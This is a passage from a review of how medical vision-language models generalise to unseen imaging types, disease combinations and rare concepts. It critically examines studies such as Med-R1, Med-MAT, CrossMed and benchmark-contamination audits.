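For example, if all four responses have the right format but only one has the right letter, the rewards are 2, 1, 1 and 1. The correct response gets $A = 1.73$ and the others get −0.58. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. The method can only reinforce answers the model already gives some of the time. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026) address this in *KEPO* by adding hints from a teacher model when every attempt fails. They trained on MRI alone and report better results on other imaging types than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

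The table gives Med-R1's accuracy on each imaging type. The third column is the average accuracy of the seven copies each trained on one of the other types, calculated from Lai and colleagues' results. The last column gives the accuracy of a much larger general-purpose model from the same family, without further training.

| Imaging type tested | Base model (2 billion) | Med-R1, trained on other types | Med-R1, trained on this type | Qwen2-VL-72B |
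|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 45.1% | 61.7% | 98.3% | 68.0% |
| MRI | 38.6% | 67.7% | 99.3% | 69.4% |
| X-ray | 39.3% | 75.1% | 95.9% | 77.2% |
| Ultrasound | 30.9% | 51.2% | 99.9% | 51.4% |
| Dermoscopy | 35.8% | 69.1% | 95.1% | 65.3% |
| Fundus photography | 43.2% | 68.2% | 92.4% | 72.6% |
| OCT | 35.1% | 68.1% | 99.2% | 72.8% |
| Microscopy | 36.9% | 67.6% | 93.5% | 67.8% |
| **Average** | **38.1%** | **66.1%** | **96.7%** | **68.1%** |

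Reinforcement learning reached 66.1% accuracy on other imaging types, 28 points above the base model. Guessing would score 25% if every question had four options, and somewhat more if some had fewer. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model on one type at a time averaged 54.1% over all eight types. Its average on the seven types not used in training can hardly have been higher, so reinforcement learning was at least 12 points more accurate on new imaging types.

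The paper's headline figure for Med-R1, 69.9%, is an average that includes the imaging type each copy was trained on. The claim that Med-R1 outperforms Qwen2-VL-72B depends on including that type. On imaging types outside its training, Med-R1 was two points behind the larger model. Lai and colleagues also trained a version to give only an answer letter, without any reasoning. It averaged 68.8% on those types, about level with the larger model. Written reasoning therefore does not seem to be what helps the model handle new imaging types.

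### What carries over from one imaging type to another

The base model may already have known many of the answers, and training on any imaging type may have taught it to answer multiple-choice questions properly. This would be a simpler explanation for the results in the table than the model learning about disease from CT scans and applying that knowledge to ultrasound.

Several of Lai and colleagues' results fit the simpler explanation. The choice of training type made little difference, since all eight copies scored between 67.5% and 72.4% overall. Rewards levelled off after 100 to 200 training steps, or at most about 800 questions, which is not much for learning radiology. Another base model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, rose from 54.2% to 72.6% when trained to answer without reasoning, while the two-billion-parameter model rose from 38.1% to 72.5%. If the training had mainly added medical knowledge,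 the model that started higher would probably have stayed ahead.

Results for new question types support the same conclusion. Lai and colleagues sorted the questions in OmniMedVQA into five types and trained a model on one type at a time. Accuracy averaged 95.3% on the trained type and 69.5% on the other four, compared with 42.6% for the base model. The easiest questions were about what kind of image was shown. The base model answered only 59.9% of these correctly, but it answered 97% to 99% correctly after training on any of the other four types, so it could presumably already tell an X-ray from a microscope slide before that training.

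However, accuracy also rose on harder questions. For disease diagnosis, it averaged 58.0% after training on other question types, compared with 36.5% for the base model and 65.7% for Qwen2-VL-72B. For lesion grading, training on diagnosis gave 73.9%, while training on the other three types gave between 55% and 57%. This difference looks more like the result of a skill shared by diagnosis and grading, since better answering habits alone should have helped about equally whichever type the model was trained on.

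Jeddi, Shaban and colleagues (2026), in *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?*, found much less transfer between imaging types. They trained on narrow tasks from MedMNIST, a collection of small standardised images. When they trained a model to name organs on CT slices, for example, its accuracy barely changed on tissue types in microscope images or eye diseases in OCT scans, although it often improved on the same organs seen from another angle.

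Jeddi and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more consistent at giving answers it already produces occasionally. They measure this with Pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is right. Pass@16 is generous for multiple-choice questions, because random guessing among four options would succeed 99% of the time, but their finding on accuracy does not depend on it.

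The two studies' results may differ because Lai and colleagues trained on a broad mix of questions, while Jeddi and colleagues trained on a single one. Jeddi and colleagues also started from a better model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored 60.3% on OmniMedVQA in Lai and colleagues' comparison, so it probably had less to learn about answering such questions.

In both studies, the unseen imaging types were missing only from the last stage of training. Jeddi and colleagues note that the base model's general training had already included many of them. Med-R1's results are still useful to a developer who has labelled data for only one imaging type, but they do not show how a model would perform on an imaging type absent from all of its training.

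### From chest X-rays to other scans of the chest

Evaluating CheXagent comes closer to such a test, because its medical training used only chest X-rays. *Worse than Random?* (Yan, He and colleagues, 2025) tested it on ProbMed, a set of 57,132 yes-or-no questions about 6,303 images. ProbMed pairs each question about a finding that is present in an image with a question about one that is absent. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so it cannot score well by always answering "yes".

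Yan and colleagues report that CheXagent scored higher on chest scans than on scans of other organs, by about 4 points on CT and 3 on MRI. They conclude that knowledge of an organ can carry over to another imaging type. The scores below come from their breakdown by organ, and those for other organs are averages weighted by number of images.

| | Chest | Other organs | Random answers, chest |
|---|---|---|---|
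| CT, both questions right | 18.6% | 14.5% | 32.7% |
| MRI, both questions right | 15.0% | 12.4% | 34.2% |
| CT, single questions | 56.8% | 51.4% | 50% |
| MRI, single questions | 44.6% | 50.6% | 50% |

The evidence for MRI is very weak. There are only 40 chest MRI scans, so a gap of 2.6 points equals about one scan's difference. When each question is counted separately, CheXagent did worse on the chest than on other organs.

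The evidence for CT is better, since there are 548 chest scans and the advantage remains when each question is scored separately. A model can score below random on the paired questions and still have some knowledge, because a tendency to answer "yes" makes it get many pairs wrong even if it recognises a few findings. But the chest questions may be easier, since Gemini Pro, a general-purpose model, also had an advantage on chest CT. Its advantage was 4.7 points by the paired measure, slightly more than CheXagent's, and 2.8 points on single questions, about half of CheXagent's. Some skill may therefore have carried over from X-ray to CT, but not enough to be useful.

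Yan and colleagues also found that CheXagent passed the organ-identification test on 73% of chest CT scans but on none of the brain CT scans. A model that always answered "chest" would produce the same pattern, so this result is not evidence of transfer. CheXagent also did not identify the imaging type of any MRI scan.

### Drawing boxes around cells

A model that can name what is in an image may still be unable to mark where it is. *In-context adaptation of VLMs for few-shot cell detection in optical microscopy* (Ganguly, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested models on drawing a box around every cell in a microscope image and naming its type. The models were general-purpose, so the results do not measure what medical training adds.

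The Micro-OD benchmark has 212 test images with 11 cell types, including blood cells, malaria parasites at different stages and cultured cells of different shapes. Part of it was probably new to every model because Ganguly and colleagues took some of the images in their own laboratory and relabelled a public collection of rat cells by shape.

To score a box, they calculate its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box:

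$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area covered by both boxes}}{\text{area covered by at least one box}}$$

Two identical boxes have an IoU of 1, which falls to 1/3 if one box slides sideways by half its width. Ganguly and colleagues pair each predicted box with at most one true box, so a model gains nothing by drawing several boxes around the same cell. Their metric, mean F1, averages F1 over 50 IoU thresholds from 0.05 to 0.70. If the thresholds are evenly spaced, a model that found and named every cell but drew every box half a width off would still score 0.44.

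With only a text description of the cell types, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode on, scored 0.06. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.03, as did OWL-ViT, a model designed to find objects from text descriptions. The models must have missed most of the cells, named them wrongly or drawn many boxes where there were no cells. Slightly inaccurate boxes cannot explain such low scores, since the lowest thresholds require hardly any overlap. Crowding may be part of the reason, as the malaria images have about 75 labelled cells each.

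Examples helped some models far more than others. With six labelled examples in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning reached 0.23, but GPT-5 reached only 0.09 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.05. The task is also hard for conventional software with so few labels. YOLO11n, a small object detector, scored consistently low with six examples.

Ganguly and colleagues separated finding cells from naming them by having another program, the Segment Anything Model, draw the boxes, so that the general-purpose models only had to name what was inside. With one example, GPT-5's score rose from 0.07 to 0.26. Drawing the boxes had therefore been its main difficulty, but 0.26 is still low. Nobody tested this version without examples, so it is unclear how well the models could name the cells from a text description alone. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

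## New combinations of familiar parts

A model that has learned what lungs look like on CT from scans of lung cancer, and what COVID looks like from X-rays, may be able to recognise COVID on CT without having trained on any CT scans of the disease. Researchers call this ability compositional generalisation. It would be useful in medicine because nobody can collect labelled images for every combination. Eleven imaging types, 14 body parts and 13 tasks give 2,002 combinations. Many of these are impossible, such as dermoscopic images of a lung, but public datasets probably cover only a small share of the rest.

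Those counts come from Med-MAT, which Cai, Chen and colleagues (2024) assembled from 106 public datasets for *Exploring Compositional Generalization of Multimodal LLMs for Medical Imaging*. They described each dataset by a triplet of imaging type, body part and task, such as (CT, lung, COVID), and merged datasets with the same triplet, which left 53 subsets.

### How Med-MAT tests a combination

For each test, Cai and colleagues hold out one subset as the target and fine-tune a model on two others that together contain the target's parts. When the target is COVID on lung CT, the other two are lung cancer on CT and COVID on lung X-rays. They compare the fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning and with a control copy fine-tuned on an equal number of Unrelated images, which come from subsets that share no part of the triplet with the target.

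The base model is LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a general-purpose model whose training data are public and include few medical images, so it is unlikely to have already learned the answers. Each subset supplies at most 3,000 training images. The questions are multiple-choice with up to four options, and the wrong options come from the same subset as the right one. The test sets have equal numbers of each label where possible, so guessing scores about 50%, 33% or 25% with two, three or four options. The wording of a question can make the task easier. One published example begins by stating that the image is a lung CT, which gives the model two of the three parts.

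The control proved necessary. On brain haemorrhage in CT scans, the untrained model scored 33%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Training on Related images raised the score to 60%, but training on Unrelated images also raised it, to 50%. So 17 of the 27 points gained from Related images required no knowledge of brains or CT.

### One success and one failure

COVID on lung CT is one of the clearest successes. The untrained model scored 47%, the control 46% and the model trained on the Related pair 72%. Even if the test had only 100 images, a 26-point gain over the control would rarely occur by chance.

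In a separate experiment, Cai and colleagues trained the model on 3,000 images from the target subset itself. It scored only 49% on COVID in lung CT, no better than guessing. Trained on all 25 of the larger subsets, including this one, it scored 89%. A single subset was apparently too little training for this task, so part of the benefit of other data may come from training on more medical images in general. That does not explain the 72%, however, because the control had as many images as the Related pair. On COVID and pneumonia in X-rays, training on the target's own images did help, giving 64% compared with 49% for the best Related pair.

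Generalisation failed for cancer on brain CT. The Related pair was brain haemorrhage on CT and brain tumours on X-ray. The untrained model scored 33%, and both the Related model and the control scored 28%. Cai and colleagues attribute most of the failures to tasks that require fine distinctions, such as grading a disease or telling COVID from other pneumonia.

Some triplets may also be mislabelled. An ordinary X-ray of the head shows the skull well but the brain hardly at all, so the images in the "X-ray, brain, tumour" subset may really be CT or MRI slices. The study's largest gain is on that subset, from 49% to 91% after training on X-rays of bones and CT scans of the brain. If the test images are CT slices, the training data already included that combination of scan type and body part.

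### Counting the successes

Cai and colleagues tested 43 combinations of this kind. They counted a result as a success if the model trained on the Related pair beat both the untrained model and the control by any margin.

| Result compared with the better of the untrained model and the control | Combinations |
|---|---|
| No gain (counted as failures) | 6 |
| 1–2 points higher | 6 |
| 3–9 points higher | 16 |
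| 10 or more points higher | 15 |

The median gain is 6 points. Related training ranked first of the three in 37 of the 43 combinations. If it had no effect, it would rank first about a third of the time, or in about 14 combinations, so this is strong evidence that it usually helps.

The smallest gains mean very little, though, because some of the tests are tiny. On a test that grades eye disease, scores rose from 11 correct answers out of 33 (33.33%) before training to 14 (42.42%) and 15 (45.45%) in repeated training runs. On bone diseases, the untrained score of 37.31% is consistent with 25 correct answers out of 67, so a "success" at 39% is one more correct answer, or two if the test is twice that size. The 43 combinations also share tests, and six of them, all successes, use this bone disease test.

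Other base models gave similar results on eight of the combinations. Qwen2-VL-7B and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision each improved on seven, and HuatuoGPT-Vision, a medical multimodal model, improved on all eight. But these comparisons are only with the untrained models, so the gains include any improvement in answering multiple-choice questions. Llama's largest gain was from 10% to 32% on a test where guessing scores at least 25%, so at least 15 of those 22 points only brought it up to chance.

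Cai and colleagues also plot accuracy against the amount of Related data, up to 3,000 images, and find that it rises steadily. But they chose these examples only from combinations that had already beaten both baselines by at least 10 points. The curves therefore cover only the strongest third of the results, and a hospital cannot use them to predict accuracy on a new combination. A second set of curves is more informative about difficult cases because it uses combinations that had failed. When the researchers added up to 2,000 images of the target, models that also had Related data reached their best accuracy sooner.

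They present the first set of curves as relevant to new diseases such as COVID-19. The benefit would come later than this suggests, because someone has to label COVID-19 on X-rays before a model can apply that knowledge to CT.

### Removing one shared part

If a model combines three parts, removing any one of them from the training data should eliminate most of the benefit. Cai and colleagues tested this on two targets, using all the Related subsets instead of a pair. Related now means sharing at least one part with the target. They limited every training set to 15,000 images, so the results do not just reflect the amount of data.

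| Training data | COVID on lung CT | COVID and pneumonia on lung X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 30% |
| Unrelated subsets | 51% | 33% |
| All Related subsets | 73% | 46% |
| Related, without the target's imaging type | 62% | 38% |
| Related, without the target's body part | 58% | 37% |
| Related, without the target's task | 48% | 36% |
| All subsets except the target | 76% | 42% |

Removing any part lowered the accuracy. On X-rays, each removal eliminated most of the benefit, as one would expect if the model needed all three parts. On CT, a model trained without any CT scans kept half of its advantage over Unrelated training, while one trained without the target's task lost all of it. Cai and colleagues accept that some generalisation remains after they remove a part, and conclude that compositional generalisation is only one of its causes.

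The result for the task is hard to interpret because the researchers group COVID diagnosis and cancer diagnosis under a broader task called "State", which means deciding whether a patient is ill. Removing the task may therefore remove practice at telling normal images from abnormal ones, as well as knowledge of COVID. Two datasets can also share a task in name only. Bone age and the grade of a prostate cancer are both "levels", but learning about one seems unlikely to help a model with the other.

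Unrelated data helped little on either target, whereas Med-R1 improved considerably on imaging types it had not been fine-tuned on. One possible reason is that Med-R1's base model already had more medical knowledge than LLaVA.

### CrossMed

*CrossMed* applies the same idea to 20,200 questions but has only five triplets. Three involve classification and two involve segmentation, in which the model picks the correct lesion outline from four masks. A Related triplet shares two parts with the target, and an Unrelated one shares at most one. These rules determine the last two columns of the table.

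| Triplet | Source | Shares two parts with | Shares nothing with |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray, chest, classification | CheXpert | X-ray segmentation | MRI segmentation |
| X-ray, chest, segmentation | SIIM-ACR | X-ray classification | MRI and CT classification |
| MRI, brain, classification | BraTS 2020 | MRI segmentation | X-ray segmentation |
| MRI, brain, segmentation | BraTS 2020 | MRI classification | X-ray and CT classification |
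| CT, lung, classification | MosMedData | None, unless "lung" counts as "chest" | X-ray and MRI segmentation |

The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B and averaged the two models' results. Classification accuracy was 83.2% after Related training and 48.7% after Unrelated training. For segmentation, the average IoU was 0.75 after Related training and 0.32 after Unrelated training.

Most of these Related tests involve a new task on a familiar kind of image. For MRI, the images themselves may be the same, because both MRI triplets come from BraTS 2020. Unless the researchers separated the patients, a model could be trained to outline the same tumours that it is later tested on grading.

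The 83.2% accuracy also comes from an easier version of the classification test, in which the wrong options are random labels. A model can often rule these out because they do not belong to that kind of image. When the wrong options came from the same triplet, accuracy fell to 41.0%. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the model had learned something, but much less than the main result suggests.

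### Better results with nothing in common

*CrossMed* includes a third condition in which the training data share no part of the triplet with the target. Classification accuracy in this condition was 58.1%, more than nine points higher than after Unrelated training, and segmentation improved from 0.32 to 0.49, even though this condition should be the hardest of the three. The paper attributes this to "robust compositional reasoning", but a model cannot recombine parts that were missing from its training data, so something else must have raised the scores.

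Chance levels could explain part of the classification result. A typical question is whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, with the options "yes", "no" and two other diseases. Only "yes" and "no" fit the question, and a model that guesses between them can reach about 50%, so the 48.7% after Unrelated training probably reflects no medical knowledge. ResNet-50, an ordinary image classifier, also scored 48.7% after Unrelated training. If the answer to 58% of the questions were "no", a model could score 58% by always choosing it. Chance levels do not explain the segmentation result, where guessing among four masks that do not overlap would give an average IoU of about 0.25.

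The mix of targets could also differ between the conditions. When the researchers trained on all five triplets, accuracy ranged from 79.5% on brain MRI to 88.7% on chest X-rays. That gap is about as large as the anomaly, so a test with more of the easy questions could produce much of the anomaly.

Finally, with so few triplets, the researchers could not vary the overlap without also varying the kind of training. The table shows that the only triplets that share nothing with a classification target are segmentation triplets. Unrelated training can include classification of other organs, which might teach a model to prefer answers that are wrong for the target. In that case, sharing one part would be worse than sharing none. Distinguishing this effect from the peculiarities of a few datasets would require many more triplets.

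Some of the reported numbers also conflict. *CrossMed* gives 83.2% as the average for X-ray and MRI in one place and as the score for X-ray alone in another, where MRI has 76.5%. The Related score for CT is 72.0% in one table and 80.1% in another. Accuracy fell to 62.0% when the researchers removed the shared imaging type, 58.0% when they removed the shared body part and 48.0% when they removed the shared task. Cai and colleagues had reported the same three figures, in the same order, for COVID on lung CT. Different models tested on different data would be unlikely to match exactly, so these three results should not count as independent confirmation until somebody repeats the experiment.

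### A theorem about shared parts

*CrossMed* also offers a mathematical argument for why overlap should help. It begins by assuming that imaging type $M$, body part $A$ and task $T$ are statistically independent:

$$P(M,A,T)=P(M)\,P(A)\,P(T)$$

Imaging modality and body part are not independent in medical images. Dermoscopy always shows skin, and fundus photography always shows the back of the eye. The two are not independent in the benchmark either. If its five triplets were equally common, two fifths of the images would be MRI scans and two fifths would show the chest. Independence would then require 16% of the images to be MRI scans of the chest, but there are none.

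The theorem concerns a model $f$ and $n$ training examples that share two parts with the target, for example the imaging type and the body part. According to the theorem, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(f)\le \hat R_{MA}(f)+\sqrt{\frac{2\left(\ln|\mathcal H|+\ln(2/\delta)\right)}{n}}$$

Here $\hat R_{MA}(f)$ is the model's average error on those $n$ examples, $|\mathcal H|$ is the number of different models that training could produce, and $R(f)$ is the average error over all triplets.

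The inequality resembles a standard result in learning theory, which limits how far a model's error on a random sample can fall below its error on the population the sample came from. In this case all the examples have the same imaging type and body part, so they can only limit the error on images of that kind. The average over all triplets also includes every other kind:

$$R(f)=\sum_{m,a}P(m)\,P(a)\,R_{m,a}(f)$$

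The examples provide information about just one term of this sum.

A simple case shows that the theorem is false even if the parts are independent. Suppose there are two imaging types, X-ray and MRI, and two body parts, chest and brain, and all four combinations are equally common. A model is always right on MRI scans of the brain and always wrong on everything else. If the $n$ examples are all MRI scans of the brain, $\hat R_{MA}(f)$ is zero, but $R(f)$ is 0.75. With 10,000 examples, 1,000 possible models and $\delta=0.05$, the theorem would limit $R(f)$ to 0.046. More examples would lower this limit without changing the model's error.

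The bound does not cover the target alone either. The training examples share its imaging type and body part but not its task, so a model could learn every training task perfectly and still fail at the missing one. Repairing the theorem would require assuming that low error on some combinations guarantees low error on others, which is what needs to be proved.

The size of the models is another obstacle. LLaVA-7B has about seven billion parameters, so at 16 bits each, $\ln|\mathcal H|$ is about 78 billion. With 4,500 examples, the most the researchers used per triplet, the square root is about 5,900. This limit is uninformative because an error rate can never exceed 1.

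### Recombination or resemblance

Without the theorem, the case for compositional generalisation depends on the experiments, and Med-MAT provides the better ones. They show that training data that overlap with the target usually help more than the same number of images without overlap, but they don't show why. The model may combine separate concepts of "CT" and "COVID", or it may just benefit from training on images that look like the test images. Lung CT scans resemble each other whatever the disease, and COVID can produce hazy patches on both X-rays and CT. Cai and colleagues encountered this problem when they treated COVID and ordinary pneumonia as separate parts. They found gains of 11 to 13 points but warned of leakage because the two diseases look alike.

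A useful check would be to train on each half of a Related pair separately. If COVID X-rays alone raised accuracy on CT scans of COVID to 72%, the lung cancer scans would have contributed nothing, and the model would not be recombining the two. If each half alone left accuracy near 50%, recombination would be much more plausible. A stricter check would use Unrelated images that resemble the target as closely as the Related ones do.

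Nobody appears to have published a replication of Med-MAT or *CrossMed* by early December 2026. The nearest new work is by Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosis by Composition*. They keep the imaging type and the organ fixed and combine findings into diseases instead. Their data are 15,609 CT scans of the liver from one institution, most of which they used for training. The method has three steps:

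1. The model learns to map 40 findings, such as low density or a well-defined margin. For each small block of the scan, it estimates the probability that each finding is present.
2. The researchers define each disease by two to five required findings, based on published guidelines. For hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver, there are four, including an enhancing capsule around the lesion.
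3. A fixed formula combines the probabilities $a_m$ of the required findings into a score for the disease:

$$S=\frac{\sum_m a_m e^{-10a_m}}{\sum_m e^{-10a_m}}$$

The formula gives by far the most weight to the lowest probability, so one missing finding is enough to rule out a disease. If three findings have a probability of 0.9 and the fourth has 0.1, the score is 0.10, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.70.

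To test an unseen disease, Hou and colleagues removed every scan that contained it and trained a new model on the rest. Their main control uses the same image encoder, scans and training procedure, but learns to match lesions with disease names instead of findings. They also gave this control the required findings in the prompt. The table shows the AUROC for each withheld disease; the means are calculated from the six results.

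| Withheld disease | Trained on disease names | Trained on disease names, findings in the prompt | Trained on findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatocellular carcinoma | 0.691 | 0.785 | 0.834 |
| Bile duct cancer within the liver | 0.828 | 0.872 | 0.932 |
| Metastasis | 0.765 | 0.825 | 0.846 |
| Haemangioma (benign blood vessel tumour) | 0.776 | 0.828 | 0.839 |
| Focal nodular hyperplasia (benign growth) | 0.532 | 0.706 | 0.801 |
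| Cyst | 0.689 | 0.726 | 0.809 |
| **Mean** | **0.714** | **0.790** | **0.844** |

This comes closer to isolating recombination than Med-MAT does, because the models learn from the same scans and differ mainly in what they learn to name. The model trained on findings also receives some extra labels from radiologists' reports, but a version without them still did significantly better than the control on all six diseases.

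Hou and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from learning findings during training. This is only partly true for detection, where about 60% of the average improvement came from putting the findings in the control's prompt. Training mattered far more for locating lesions. On hepatocellular carcinoma, the overlap between predicted and true lesions (from 0 to 1) was 0.376 for the model trained on findings and 0.249 for the control, and the control's overlap fell to 0.019 when its prompt included the findings.

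However, not all the parts were familiar. Every disease requires at least one finding that none of the other five requires, so removing the disease leaves few or no labelled examples of that finding. For cysts, this applies to four of the five required findings, yet the AUROC was 0.809. The model may have recognised the missing findings from their names, which a text encoder trained on biomedical literature had already placed near related terms. Some of its score may also have come from detecting any lesion at all, if the comparison scans included healthy livers.

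Because the formula is fixed, the experiment shows that developers can build recombination into a system, but not that LLaVA recombines anything when it recognises COVID on CT. The advantage was also smaller on scans from elsewhere. On a public collection with four of the six diseases, the mean AUROC for withheld diseases was 0.639 for the model trained on findings and 0.593 for the control. Training the first model on all six diseases raised its mean to 0.743.

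## Earlier exposure to the concept or the test

A model can succeed on a supposedly unseen disease because its training data already covered it. If the data included the concept, as when radiology reports mention tuberculosis, the word "unseen" is misleading, but the score can still be a fair measure of how well the model recognises the disease. The score is unreliable if the training data included the test's own images, questions or answers, which researchers call contamination, because the model may be recalling answers it could not work out for a new patient.

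### How often a concept appears in the training data

The best-known evidence on concepts comes from general image models. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, took 4,029 concepts, such as kinds of bird, food and aircraft, from 27 tests. They counted each concept in five public training collections of between 3 million and 400 million images with captions:

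1. Software searches the captions for the concept. If its name has several words, a caption must contain all of them.
2. An image-tagging model estimates the probability that each image shows the concept, and an image counts if this is above 0.7.
3. The frequency $f$ is the number of image-caption pairs that pass both checks.

The second check matters because captions often don't reflect what their images show. In 5% to 36% of pairs, depending on the collection, the image and its caption shared no concept.

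The researchers then compared these counts with the zero-shot accuracy of contrastive models trained on the same collections. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the frequency grew tenfold:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\log_{10} f$$

For one model trained on 12 million pairs, average accuracy was 21% on concepts with 1 to 10 matching pairs, 28% with 10 to 100, 39% with 100 to 1,000 and 50% with 1,000 to 10,000. That makes $b$ about 10 percentage points. At this rate, a concept with 100 examples and an accuracy of 30% would need 900 more examples to reach 40%, and another 9,000 to reach 50%.

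Near-copies could have caused the trend, since a collection with many pictures of a bird is more likely to include some that resemble the test images. Udandarao and colleagues therefore analysed a model trained without the 50 million images most similar to the test images. Its accuracy was much lower overall, but the trend remained. Rare concepts may also be difficult for other reasons, which is harder to rule out. Many of the rarest are bird species or aircraft models that look much like related ones.

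The results for concepts with a count of zero are the most relevant to zero-shot claims. The table shows average accuracy by frequency.

| Training collection | Model | No matching pairs | 1–10 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M (3 million pairs) | ResNet-50 | 5.1% | 13.9% | 44.3% |
| CC-12M (12 million) | ResNet-50 | 12.9% | 21.5% | 50.4% |
| YFCC-15M (15 million) | ResNet-50 | 16.5% | 19.6% | 40.0% |
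| LAION-400M (400 million) | ViT-L-14 | 60.4% | 58.9% | 76.7% |

Udandarao and colleagues conclude that accuracy is significantly lower on concepts with a count of zero than on the others. This is true for the smaller collections, but for LAION-400M accuracy was as high on these concepts as on those with 1 to 10 matches. An accuracy of 60% on concepts absent from training would be impressive zero-shot recognition. However, a count of zero does not prove that a concept was absent, because the researchers set a strict threshold for the image tagger and the counts probably miss many examples. In their statistics on rare concepts, the red-necked grebe has a count of zero, although 400 million captioned web images almost certainly include a few of this waterbird. The researchers left concepts with a count of zero out of their main analysis for this reason.

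Frequency also affects combinations of familiar concepts. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) tested CLIP on synthetic images that pair an ordinary object with an accessory. Its measure of how strongly the training captions associate two words $x$ and $y$ is pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(x,y)=\log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

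CLIP's accuracy had a correlation of 0.97 with a measure of how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. CLIP therefore did worse on pairs that rarely occur together, even if each word was common. A medical model may likewise find some new combinations of imaging type and disease easier than others because the literature mentions them together more often.

### Frequency in medical data

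Medical topics vary in frequency at least as much as everyday ones. *Beyond Captions* (2026) compared samples of rare and common topics in PubMed Central, a public archive of biomedical articles. The rare topics had 2 to 20 articles each, and the common ones had 419 to 104,919.

The nearest medical counterpart to Udandarao and colleagues' analysis is much smaller. In *Reference-Guided Data Curation for 3D Medical Vision-Language Pretraining* (November 2026), Patsatzi, Kumar and colleagues trained the contrastive model Merlin on about 15,000 abdominal CT scans with their reports, then tested it on 30 findings. The correlation between a finding's number of positive training scans and its zero-shot F1 was 0.35, which would explain about 12% of the variation in F1 between findings. With only 30 findings, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.01 to 0.63. Patsatzi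 and colleagues call the analysis descriptive.

They also trained the model on just 4,500 scans, which they selected from two institutions for their similarity to a reference set. The mean F1 was almost the same (0.742 compared with 0.741), so the choice of examples can apparently matter as much as their number. The correlation with frequency changed to −0.16, which is also compatible with zero.

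Some rare findings are easy to recognise from few examples. *Disease-Centric Vision-Language Pretraining with Hybrid Visual Encoding for 3D Computed Tomography* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.942 for pneumothorax with 127 positive training scans, and 0.910 for honeycombing (clusters of small cysts in a scarred lung) with 186. The paper attributes these results to its model's design, but both findings also look distinctive on CT. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* reports that performance on chest X-rays fell steadily from common to very rare diseases. However, those systems had training labels for every disease, and average precision tends to be lower for rare diseases anyway.

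Frequency therefore seems to predict accuracy less well in medicine than in everyday photographs, but the correlations are not directly comparable. Udandarao and colleagues averaged the accuracy of many concepts within each frequency range, which hides most of the variation between individual concepts. Patsatzi and colleagues had too few findings to average this way.

For many medical models, nobody outside the company can count how often a concept appeared in the training data. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) examines MedGemma, Google's medical multimodal model, whose exact training data are not public. The model classified nearly all images of lupus as basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The study suggests, based only on these errors, that MedGemma's training included too few images of rarer conditions. It also found that the model had learned general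 dermatological terms, so a model may have been trained on text about a disease without learning to recognise it in images.

### Four tests for contamination

In June 2026, Xu, Wu and Ryu published *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, which they believe is the first controlled audit of contamination in medical multimodal models. They examined four collections of questions about medical images that have been available online for years: SLAKE and VQA-RAD, which cover radiology; PathVQA, which covers pathology; and OmniMedVQA, which covers many imaging types.

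The audit covers two medical models, CheXagent and MedGemma, and three general ones, InternVL3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision. As controls, Xu and colleagues used BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, general models from 2023 with no documented training on medical questions. A detector that gives a positive result for a control is probably responding to something other than contamination.

#### Searching for the test images

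Xu and colleagues looked for copies of test images in PMC-OA-beta, a collection of 1.85 million figures from PubMed Central that many developers use for training. They used an encoder to turn each image into an embedding, then measured the distance from each test image to its nearest figure. They flagged a test image if this distance was smaller than the nearest-neighbour distances of 99% of a sample of the figures. They did this with both a smaller and a larger version of the SigLIP encoder.

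In SLAKE, the smaller encoder flagged 19.8% of the test images and the larger one 4.2%. The test split has 96 images according to *BESTMVQA* (2023), so these percentages correspond to 19 and 4 images. Xu and colleagues inspected all 20 images that either encoder had flagged. In 19 cases the nearest figure showed the same view of a different patient, and the other was a possible copy. An encoder trained on web images represents two frontal chest X-rays similarly, so this method is better at finding similar images than copies.

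Xu and colleagues' figures show that the two encoders flagged 4.9% and 0.9% of the test questions in VQA-RAD, and four to five times those rates in SLAKE. However, their paper describes the rate for SLAKE as one to two orders of magnitude higher.

To check whether the flagged images gave the models an advantage, the researchers also measured the probability that each model assigned to the correct answer for each question. The average difference between flagged and unflagged questions, in natural-log units per token, ranged from −0.22 for CheXagent to +0.27 for Qwen2.5-VL, and was +0.03 for BLIP-2, the control. Because the signs are mixed, they conclude that the overlap has no detectable effect. This is reasonable for the models as a group, but Qwen2.5-VL's difference is much larger than the control's, and Qwen2.5-VL was also the only model with a positive result on SLAKE in the order test.

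#### Testing the order of the questions

The order test relies on the fact that the order of questions in a published file is usually arbitrary. A model that has memorised the file may find the published order more probable than a random one. The test has three steps:

1. Calculate a score for the questions in their published order, using the probabilities that the model assigns to the answers.
2. Shuffle the questions 10,000 times and calculate the score for each shuffled order.
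3. Count the shuffles that score at least as high as the published order. If there are $k$ of them, the p-value is $(k+1)/10{,}001$.

A very small p-value means that hardly any shuffled order did as well as the published one. The table gives Xu and colleagues' p-values, with a dash for combinations that have no published value.

| Model | SLAKE | VQA-RAD | PathVQA | OmniMedVQA (public copy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
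| InternVL3-8B | 0.667 | 0.139 | 0.694 | 0.0001 or less |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0005 | 0.585 | 0.990 | 0.0001 or less |
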